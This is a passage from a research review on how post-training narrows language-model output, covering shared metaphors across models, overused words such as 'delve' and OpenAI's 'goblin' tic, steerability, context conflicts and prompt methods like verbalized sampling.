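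Choosing the most common answer can also expose a wrong default. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the most common answer was correct less often than a single sampled answer, both in the base model (8.6 per cent compared with 10.0) and in the final Think model (6.9 compared with 8.6). The gap already existed in the base model, which fits a misconception learned in pretraining. The results don't clearly support Karouzos and colleagues' argument that collapse amplifies such errors, because the largest fall, from 12.2 to 8.2 per cent, occurred in an RL-Zero model that had kept nearly all of its diversity on this test.

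Open-ended tasks have no answer key to separate useful variety from mistakes. On story prompts, the final Think and Instruct models each lost 63 per cent of the base model's diversity, yet GPT-4.1-mini preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Some of the lost variety was probably stories that rambled or ignored the prompt. But GPT-4.1-mini is also post-trained and may favour the same kind of story, so its preferences can't show how much of the lost variety was useful.

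The problem is most serious for questions about values, where different answers may represent different legitimate views. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the Think line lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to score whether pairs of answers contradicted each other, with scores above 1 indicating contradiction on balance and scores below 1 indicating agreement. The base model scored 1.09, the Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers were more alike than the base model's but still slightly contradictory on balance. The classifier can't distinguish differences of opinion from simple inconsistency.

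### Similar answers from different models

A default that appears in one model may also appear in others. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 70 language models and gave detailed results for 25. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, the embeddings of one model's answers to one request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

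The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. For each request, Jiang and colleagues selected the 50 most similar answers from all the models. These came from about eight models on average. If no two models overlapped, all 50 would come from one model.

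The survey's main example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". In a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also obtained answers from 43 of the models in the original survey. Claude Fable 5 classified each answer by what the answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and 90.2 per cent of the original ones.

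Weaving, the supposed theme of the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the original answers and was less common than the image of a thief. The rest of the answers used many different images, each of them rare. The two groups appeared mostly because the plot compressed high-dimensional embeddings into two dimensions. In the new data, for time and 11 other topics, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. Three clustering methods found from four to more than 40 groups, depending on the method and topic, so the number of clusters is not well defined.

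This correction makes the default look stronger, because the models had one dominant metaphor instead of two. Some of the variety in the new answers also came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one, 85.1 per cent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. However, time is not a typical topic. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it had the highest average similarity among answers from the same model.

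### The missing baseline

The similarity scores are harder to interpret than the count of rivers. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with randomly paired answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of the large gap between that baseline and 0.8 comes from shared topic, because random pairs mostly answer different requests, while any two sensible metaphors about time will have a good deal in common.

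To make the comparison fairer, Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs with a clustering algorithm and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs identified by clustering and 0.70 for pairs identified by labelling. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

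An effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues found that even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, so more recent assistants show no sign of being more varied by this measure.

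Their baseline may be too strict, because it uses answers written by models. If all the models write in a similar style, even their different ideas will have similar embeddings, and the baseline will include that shared similarity. Comparing the models with people would help, but neither team has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers and discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

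People might also choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that uses it often may be reproducing a human default. But it is unclear whether people would use it in 80 or 90 per cent of their answers.

The number of models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. If the models were indistinguishable, a random selection of 50 answers would include about 22 of the 25 models. The observed figure of eight is between that and complete separation, which shows some overlap, but it is hard to call high or low without knowing what the figure would be for 25 independent writers.

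The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It calls the two groups "visually prominent regions" of the plot and warns that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

### Why finished models can't reveal the source

Measuring the similarity between finished models, however accurately, would not show where their common defaults came from. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination among the possible causes, but do not determine which are responsible.

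Separate base models could all learn to favour the river as a metaphor for time because developers draw on much of the same web text, where the metaphor is standard. Post-training could also make models similar, since companies may reward similar qualities and train on answers from the same assistants. For example, Olmo 3's SFT examples came from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT models, so if the model uses the same metaphor as GPT-4.1, it could have learned it from those examples.

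Pretraining and post-training can also produce the similarity together. Suppose two base models tell the same three jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If each picks independently, they tell the same joke 38 per cent of the time. If separate companies then sharpen the models as in the earlier example, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the models agree 64 per cent of the time. Post-training makes the models more alike even though the companies share no post-training data, because pretraining has already made the same joke the most likely one in both.

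To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same open-ended requests to several base models and to the assistants built from them, adding a few examples to help the base models follow the format. If the river metaphor was just as dominant before post-training as after it, pretraining would be the main source. If the base models preferred different metaphors and the assistants converged on one, similar post-training would be the more likely cause. If every base model moderately preferred the river and every assistant preferred it much more strongly, that would suggest post-training had sharpened a preference learned in pretraining.

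The test would work best with older base models. Web text now includes a lot of chatbot writing, so a newer base model may have picked up the habits of earlier assistants during pretraining. Agreement among newer base models would therefore not prove that a default came from human writing.

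## Tracing overused words to a training stage

Overused words are easier to trace than shared metaphors, because researchers can count a word in training data, in a base model's output and in the answers that raters prefer. The best-known case is "delve". In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024.

### The search for the source of "delve"

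Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more frequent in PubMed between 2020 and 2024. Starting from the largest increases, they kept the first 50 words whose rise had no obvious cause, which excluded words such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the 50 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "realm", were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

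If these words were frequent in pretraining text, imitation alone could explain why the model uses them so often. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Juzek and Ward searched PubMed, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection made up mostly of news. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, while the highest rate in any of these sources was 3.2. Juzek and Ward conclude that training data is probably not the cause, although "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were each more common in at least one of the four sources than in ChatGPT's abstracts. A further search found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any national variety of English, so the theory about raters' dialects is no better supported for these words than it is for em dashes.

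Juzek and Ward next compared the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, which had been through fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured average entropy per word, which is lower for more predictable text. The base model scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so post-training had made ChatGPT's style the more predictable of the two. This points to post-training in general, but the measure covers every word of an abstract, so it can't show that the 21 words caused the difference. The pattern was weaker in newer models. The Llama 3 chat model's scores were almost equal, and ChatGPT's abstracts were already slightly more predictable for the base version of Llama 3.1.

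To test human feedback directly, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings of 30 pairs remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). The preference was significant in the half of the pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, while ratings of the remaining pairs were close to evenly split.

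Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. They also criticize their own materials because they had required ChatGPT to use particular words, and an abstract that must include "surpasses" when nothing in the research surpasses anything will be worse. After this study, human feedback was still a plausible explanation, but its only support was the Llama comparison, which could not separate the effects of RLHF from those of fine-tuning.

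### What a test of raters adds

Juzek and Ward (2025) followed up with a better comparison in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct and asked each model to continue them. Each produced more than two million words. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the Instruct model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4.

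The second increase is 8,342 per cent, but 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the sample, so the exact percentage means little. The general pattern is more reliable. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more than the human authors did in the real second halves. The 814 included 28 of the 32 words earlier research named as typical of AI text.

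In this model family, the overuse mostly appeared after pretraining. The comparison doesn't show which later stage was responsible, because Meta used both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward favour DPO, arguing that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse of words. That is a weak reason to rule out SFT, since SFT caused the largest average loss of diversity in Olmo 3. Some of the 814 words also became more frequent for reasons unrelated to taste. "Radar" rose by 2,590 per cent because several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on the subject.

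Comparing frequencies can show that a word became more common, but not whether approval was the reason. A preference experiment tests whether people would reward the word. Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. They scored each version by adding up its words' percentage increases in frequency from Llama Base to Llama Instruct and dividing the total by 1,000. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length, with average scores of 7.2 and 1.7. This method avoids forcing words into a text where they don't belong.

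They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they excluded inattentive participants and hasty answers, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4 per cent of the time.

Even such a small preference could matter in training. Preference methods usually assume that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference in their rewards, so a split of 52.4 to 47.6 implies a reward difference of about 0.1. Under the formula for the optimum, that difference would multiply the odds of the high-scoring version by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. These figures are illustrative and assume that the reward reproduces the preference exactly.

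The evidence for the preference itself is weaker than reported. Juzek and Ward report a significant result (p < 0.01) from a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated many pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and pairs, but they tested its estimate against zero when the relevant comparison is with 50 per cent. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, which is not significant by the usual standard.

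The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also doesn't fit. When the high-scoring version in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. They may have recognized the word as typical of chatbots, as in the earlier study, but this explanation came after the result. The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained one of the original 21 words. It supports the idea that raters mildly favour this style of vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they caused the overuse of "delve".

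### OpenAI's goblins

A developer can examine its own reward scores and training examples, which outside researchers seldom see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

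A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT offered several personalities, each with its own system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The prompt for the Nerdy personality included instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

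The prompt could have caused part of this difference, since it encourages whimsical language. But mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the personality training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

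That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the words also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. This suggests that training under one prompt had changed the model's behaviour under others. The rates themselves could still have been far apart, for example if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 per cent of answers with the prompt and from 0.04 to 0.12 per cent without it.

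Finally, OpenAI searched the SFT examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin", along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. The company describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, the model produces the tic more often, and developers then use its answers as SFT examples.

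OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that the model-comparison site LMArena also observed this tendency.

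OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress the habit. NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins, Gremlins'*, citing Wired, reports that it bans goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, which also discourage em dashes. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the ban worked, but it published a command that launches Codex without the goblin instructions, so anyone could measure the effect.

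This is OpenAI's own account, and it is hard to check because the company does not state how many datasets it audited, how much higher the scores were, or how often the base model mentioned goblins. The comparison of rewards also does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style, since answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. If the reward favoured the style, the habit would still come from the reward, but filtering out the word would not remove the cause. Training the model again without the reward would be the most convincing test, but OpenAI reports no such result.

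### How to assign a habit to a stage

OpenAI knew where to look because the word's use was uneven across conditions, but a habit can spread beyond the conditions in which it was trained. Motivated by the goblin affair, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned each model under a single system prompt, on answers that always included the word "Goblin", and then tried other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39 per cent under others. An investigator who saw only the finished model could easily have missed the link to the training prompt.

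The habit spread less when the training prompt was more distinctive. When Zhao and colleagues trained under a prompt for a playful mentor, which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, goblin mentions were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than elsewhere. This makes the spread in ChatGPT somewhat surprising, but earlier training can make a habit spread more. When they first trained the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained it again under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. A similar effect may have helped later rewards spread the habit in ChatGPT once goblin-filled answers had entered OpenAI's general SFT data. The parallel is loose, because Zhao and colleagues used imitation, while OpenAI's first step was a reward.

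Reward scores are more informative when the two answers differ only in the suspected habit. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a collection of human writing. They rewrote each sentence as "Y, not X" and left the rest of the answer alone. Even where there was no need to deny X, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth favoured it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the new order.

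The three preferences persisted among pairs with equal scores for general quality, so better writing probably doesn't explain them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the same construction in English to RLHF, but only by analogy, and concedes that it extends a finding about single words to a whole phrase. Peng and colleagues provide the test of rewards that it lacks, though nobody outside the companies knows whether the commercial models learned from similar rewards. They also report that both SFT and preference optimization tended to make the phrase more frequent in open models, so a reward that favours a habit may not be its only source.

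Measuring how often a base model produces an overused word can rule out the simplest pretraining explanation, that the base model already overuses it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". He then made the same request about 200 times at each training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never gave that answer. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent, but it fell to 7 per cent after DPO and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning. The later stages thus weakened a habit that SFT had introduced, which is the opposite of what one would expect if raters' approval had created it. Two smaller models from open training pipelines did not produce "serendipity" at any stage, so the result may not apply widely.

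Pretraining may have contributed to an answer even if the base model never gave it. A base model given a bare request may continue it in many irrelevant ways, so its rate for any one answer will be low. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities of about six leading candidates in each of 96 categories, such as trees and tools. The base models already ranked the assistants' favourite answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. In many cases SFT seems to have fixed the model on an answer that pretraining had already made the strongest candidate. Counting sampled answers would attribute such a default to SFT, even though comparing the candidates suggests that it comes at least partly from pretraining.

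Searching the training data can identify a plausible source, if the data is public. Parikh found "serendipity" in only 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a fictional tool returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). This link is only a correlation. To confirm that those examples are the origin, someone would have to delete them, repeat the training and see whether the word disappeared from the model's output.

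Word counts can also mislead in the other direction. Among the 122 different words that the models picked, "serendipity" ranked only 113th by frequency in general text. A word's overall frequency can differ greatly from its frequency in answers to a particular request, and models learn both in pretraining. The same problem affects the search for "delve", because news articles and Wikipedia are poor substitutes for scientific abstracts. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's text with human writing with a similar purpose and audience, and the PubMed abstracts come closest to that.

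### When pretraining already contains assistant text

All of these methods work best if the base model has seen little text from assistants, but such base models are becoming less common. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between general pretraining and post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), this phase often combines ordinary pretraining text with specialized material and data formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) explains that the model still learns by predicting the next token. Midtraining therefore applies the pretraining objective to data that includes some of the content of post-training.

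*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that recent coding models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, go through midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, mainly long records of software agents at work. A "base" model released after this phase may already have some habits of an assistant. Comparing it with the finished model would then understate how much instruction data contributes to those habits. Researchers can avoid this error by using a checkpoint from before midtraining, if the developer releases one.

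Ordinary web text also brings assistant habits into pretraining. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for pretraining. They combined two AI-text detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

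Visokay and colleagues counted a page if it contained any chatbot text, including text that AI had only edited, and developers filter what they collect. The finding therefore does not mean that a quarter of the words in a new pretraining set come from chatbots. The share of pages with such text also ranged from 11.6 per cent on the best-connected domains to 27.5 per cent on the least connected. Even so, the share is large enough to affect the habits of a new base model.

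"Delve" shows why it is difficult to trace an overused word to a training stage. "Delves" was rare in abstracts from 2020 and about 70 times as common in those from 2024. If a base model pretrained on the 2024 abstracts uses the word freely, comparing the model before and after post-training will correctly show that it learned the word in pretraining. But the word may have become common in those abstracts because of how an earlier assistant was trained.

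The overuse of "goblin" spread by a shorter route, from a reward in one model's training to another model's SFT examples. The stage at which a model learned a habit can therefore differ from the process that first made the habit common. Olmo 3's narrow answers may be another example, if it inherited them from its teachers.

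## Whether examples, context and prompt wording change each kind of response

A user who wants something other than a model's default response can only change the prompt, whichever stage of training produced the default. Post-training often makes models less responsive to examples, and to brief statements that contradict what they learned in pretraining. But some ways of wording a request restore much of the variety that post-training removed.

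### Steering a model with examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability elicitation from in-context steerability. In capability elicitation, examples in the prompt call up knowledge the model already has. A few translated sentences, for instance, can help a base model recognize that the task is translation, but it already knows both languages. In-context steerability is the ability to override a prior with new information from the prompt. The prior is the set of probabilities the model would give to possible answers without that information. A model needs this ability to write an email in a user's own style, because the user's examples contain information it lacks and it must depart from its usual style to use them.

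Spectrum Suite measures steerability with more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many of the tasks, the prompt lists one person's answers to earlier questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. Other tasks give the model numbers drawn at random from a distribution, and it has to infer the distribution.

Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats with each finished model and counted only the best result, which gave the finished models a small advantage. Even so, out of 76 comparisons, the finished model was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 and significantly more accurate in 7, with no significant difference in 33 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which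 is close to what preference optimization trains a model to do.

Finished models had not become worse at using examples in general. On eight ordinary benchmarks, where examples mostly elicit skills the model already has, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

Much of the damage to steerability was overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, post-training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent, but raised its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer) from 1.50 to 4.10. That is equivalent to the probability of the real answer falling from about 22 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, Gemma and Qwen had higher losses after post-training in all 50 comparisons. Llama's results were more mixed.

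Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations without choosing between them. Post-training may create priors too strong for examples to override, it may train models too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or it may overfit them to particular benchmarks. Overconfidence is consistent with strong priors, but training mainly on questions with one right answer would also make a model overconfident. The tests also don't show where a prior came from. Gemma's prediction of a survey answer could reflect opinions that are common on the web or opinions that raters liked.

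Post-training need not reduce steerability. Spectrum Tuning fine-tunes a base model on long lists of answers from the same person or the same distribution, which trains it to adjust its predictions to the examples it has seen. On multiple-choice tasks from data sources outside the training set, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was better in 3, worse in 2 and about the same in 10. The training started from base models, so the results do not show that an assistant can regain lost steerability.

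### Examples with reversed labels

An earlier paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), tested a more direct conflict between examples and pretraining. The prompt showed sentences with their labels reversed, so positive sentences carried the label "negative" and vice versa. The model then labeled a new sentence. The scoring used the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero.

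Google's base model PaLM scored as low as 31 per cent, which means it usually followed the examples. Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning), never reversed its answers more often than random guessing would. But Flan-PaLM learned more easily from examples whose labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". With these labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points.

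The same paper also shows that a post-trained model can still follow reversed labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained to imitate highly rated samples, scored 90.3 per cent with normal labels and 22.5 per cent with reversed ones, so it followed the reversal well. The score alone doesn't show whether the post-training helped or hurt, and the paper's analysis of instruction tuning compares only PaLM with Flan-PaLM.

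Flan-PaLM probably failed because its training examples used labels in their ordinary sense. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels on some datasets, even though none of the training examples had reversed labels. The models in both papers are long out of date, but the results are early evidence that post-training can strengthen or weaken a response learned in pretraining, depending on the data.

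### How fine-tuning changes the hold of a proverb

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked this change throughout fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three instruction datasets and repeatedly tested whether the models would follow a prompt that contradicted their knowledge. One test was Memo Trap, the set of proverbs with altered endings.

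Llama 2's accuracy on Memo Trap rose from 40 to 70 per cent during training on the Tulu dataset, then declined as training continued. It peaked well before the end of the first pass through the dataset. Accuracy on questions about invented world events also rose, from 40 to almost 90 per cent, before it fell. Average accuracy on the conflict tests rose from 30 to 60 per cent and fell back to around 35, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced the model's reliance on memorized text at first and later increased it again.

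Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples in which the context repeats a fact the model has already memorized. Suppose one example states that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played, and another does the same for Einstein. The model has memorized nothing about Emmy, so it can answer only from the context. Early in training, its errors on examples like Emmy's are large and dominate the weight updates, which teaches it to use the context. After that, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, which the model can answer equally well from memory, and training shifts it back towards relying on memory.

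To test this explanation, they removed the quarter of the Alpaca dataset whose answers were easiest to predict without the context. The decline on the world-events questions almost disappeared, but it remained when they kept only examples with some context. Performance on questions about capitals still declined after they removed examples about countries and capitals, so the model had not simply memorized facts that contradicted the test. This is good evidence about factual questions, but it is less certain that the same examples cause the decline on Memo Trap, where the prompt contains an instruction and no passage to read.

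The proposed remedies also worked differently on proverbs and facts. Adding question-and-answer examples with false facts to Alpaca made the model better at following altered biographies but not at the proverbs in Memo Trap. Updating only the weights that control attention helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or the proverbs. Models learn both facts and proverbs in pretraining, but training that helped override one did not necessarily help override the other. Telling the model to prioritize the context over its own knowledge did not prevent the decline, just as warnings recovered little of the loss on altered puzzles.

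### Brief contradictions and longer passages

A more recent study found a larger effect of post-training, but only for some prompts. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave false information to the base and post-trained versions of three small models. Some prompts contained a single false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays basketball." Others added a short passage saying that he had joined the NBA and won praise for his play. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed the false information.

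| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, finished | Passage, base | Passage, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Post-training made all three models much more likely to reject the single sentence, but it made little difference with the longer passage. The memorized fact was the same in both conditions, so its strength alone can't explain the difference. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models relied more on stored knowledge when a passage was less plausible, and that conflict with stored knowledge did not harm performance on tasks that required no knowledge.

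Rejecting the false sentence may not be a mistake. The prompt states a falsehood without asking the model to accept it, and a user may well want an assistant to be sceptical. In Memo Trap, by contrast, the user asks for an unusual ending. Some of the drop also came from answers that gave neither sport, or neither of the two candidate facts in other questions. With Gemma, such answers rose from 0 to 48 of 870 prompts. The results of Pandere and colleagues therefore show that finished models give the memorized fact more often when the prompt merely states a false one, but not that they are less likely to follow instructions.

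Llama 2's average in Goyal and colleagues' experiment ended slightly above its starting point, while all three newer models ended far below theirs. The two results are compatible because Goyal and colleagues studied one round of supervised fine-tuning, whereas companies put finished models through longer post-training on different data, and because the tests differed.

A similar experiment on a trained habit would compare an unexplained ban on bullet points with one that gives a reason, such as that a speaker will read the answer aloud. Neither paper ran such an experiment, so it is unknown whether supporting detail weakens trained habits as much as it weakens memorized facts.

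### Asking for a distribution of answers

Verbalized Sampling changes the request rather than adding examples or facts. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for several and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system prompt that asks for five responses, each with a text and a numeric probability. The prompt tells the model to sample them at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10.

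They tested Verbalized Sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each prompt. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. By embedding distance, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as 30 answers to the plain request. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three of the examples from the plain request were about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The examples from Verbalized Sampling were about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a song.

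Asking for several answers at once accounts for part of the gain. A model that writes five jokes in a row can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. Human raters scored the differences between answers on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

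Asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but it made almost no difference for stories until the prompt also asked for probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a related effect in metaphors about time, where some of the variety came from responses that offered several metaphors at once.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from one model, Tulu 3 70B after DPO, on one task, continuing poems. Its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. With the plain request, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO, which is 23.8 per cent of the base level. With Verbalized Sampling, it was around 30 per cent at every stage. After DPO, the method therefore recovered more than half of the diversity lost with the plain request, but the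 score was still a third below the base model's.

Zhang and colleagues explain both this result and the collapse itself by sharpening, in which post-training makes a model favour the most typical answer. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while the most typical answer to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a varied list. On their account, the prompt changes the kind of answer that sharpening favours without making the model any less sharpened.

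They support this with a request to name US states. Plain requests mostly produced California, Texas and a few others. When Claude 4 Sonnet stated a probability for each state, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset. This suggests that the model had retained frequency information that its usual answers didn't show. It does not prove that the model can report its own probabilities, because anyone who knows which states are large and famous could make a similar estimate.

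Verbalized Sampling only indirectly tests whether a model will drop a default on request, since the user never names the usual joke and forbids it. The version that asks for improbable answers tests this more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more diverse answers as the prompt lowered the maximum probability, so it responded in the right direction to a request for less typical answers. The larger models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved by 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller models from the same companies, and the quality of their answers suffered less.

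### Removing the chat template

Messages to an assistant normally pass through a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Pretraining data contains little text in this format, while post-training examples almost always use it. The template could therefore cue habits learned in post-training even when the user's words stay the same.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) sent the same requests to five instruction-tuned models with and without a chat template. Answers were more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For example, removing it raised the embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations of short stories from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little. Even prompts that used the plain words "user" and "assistant" produced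 less diverse answers than bare requests.

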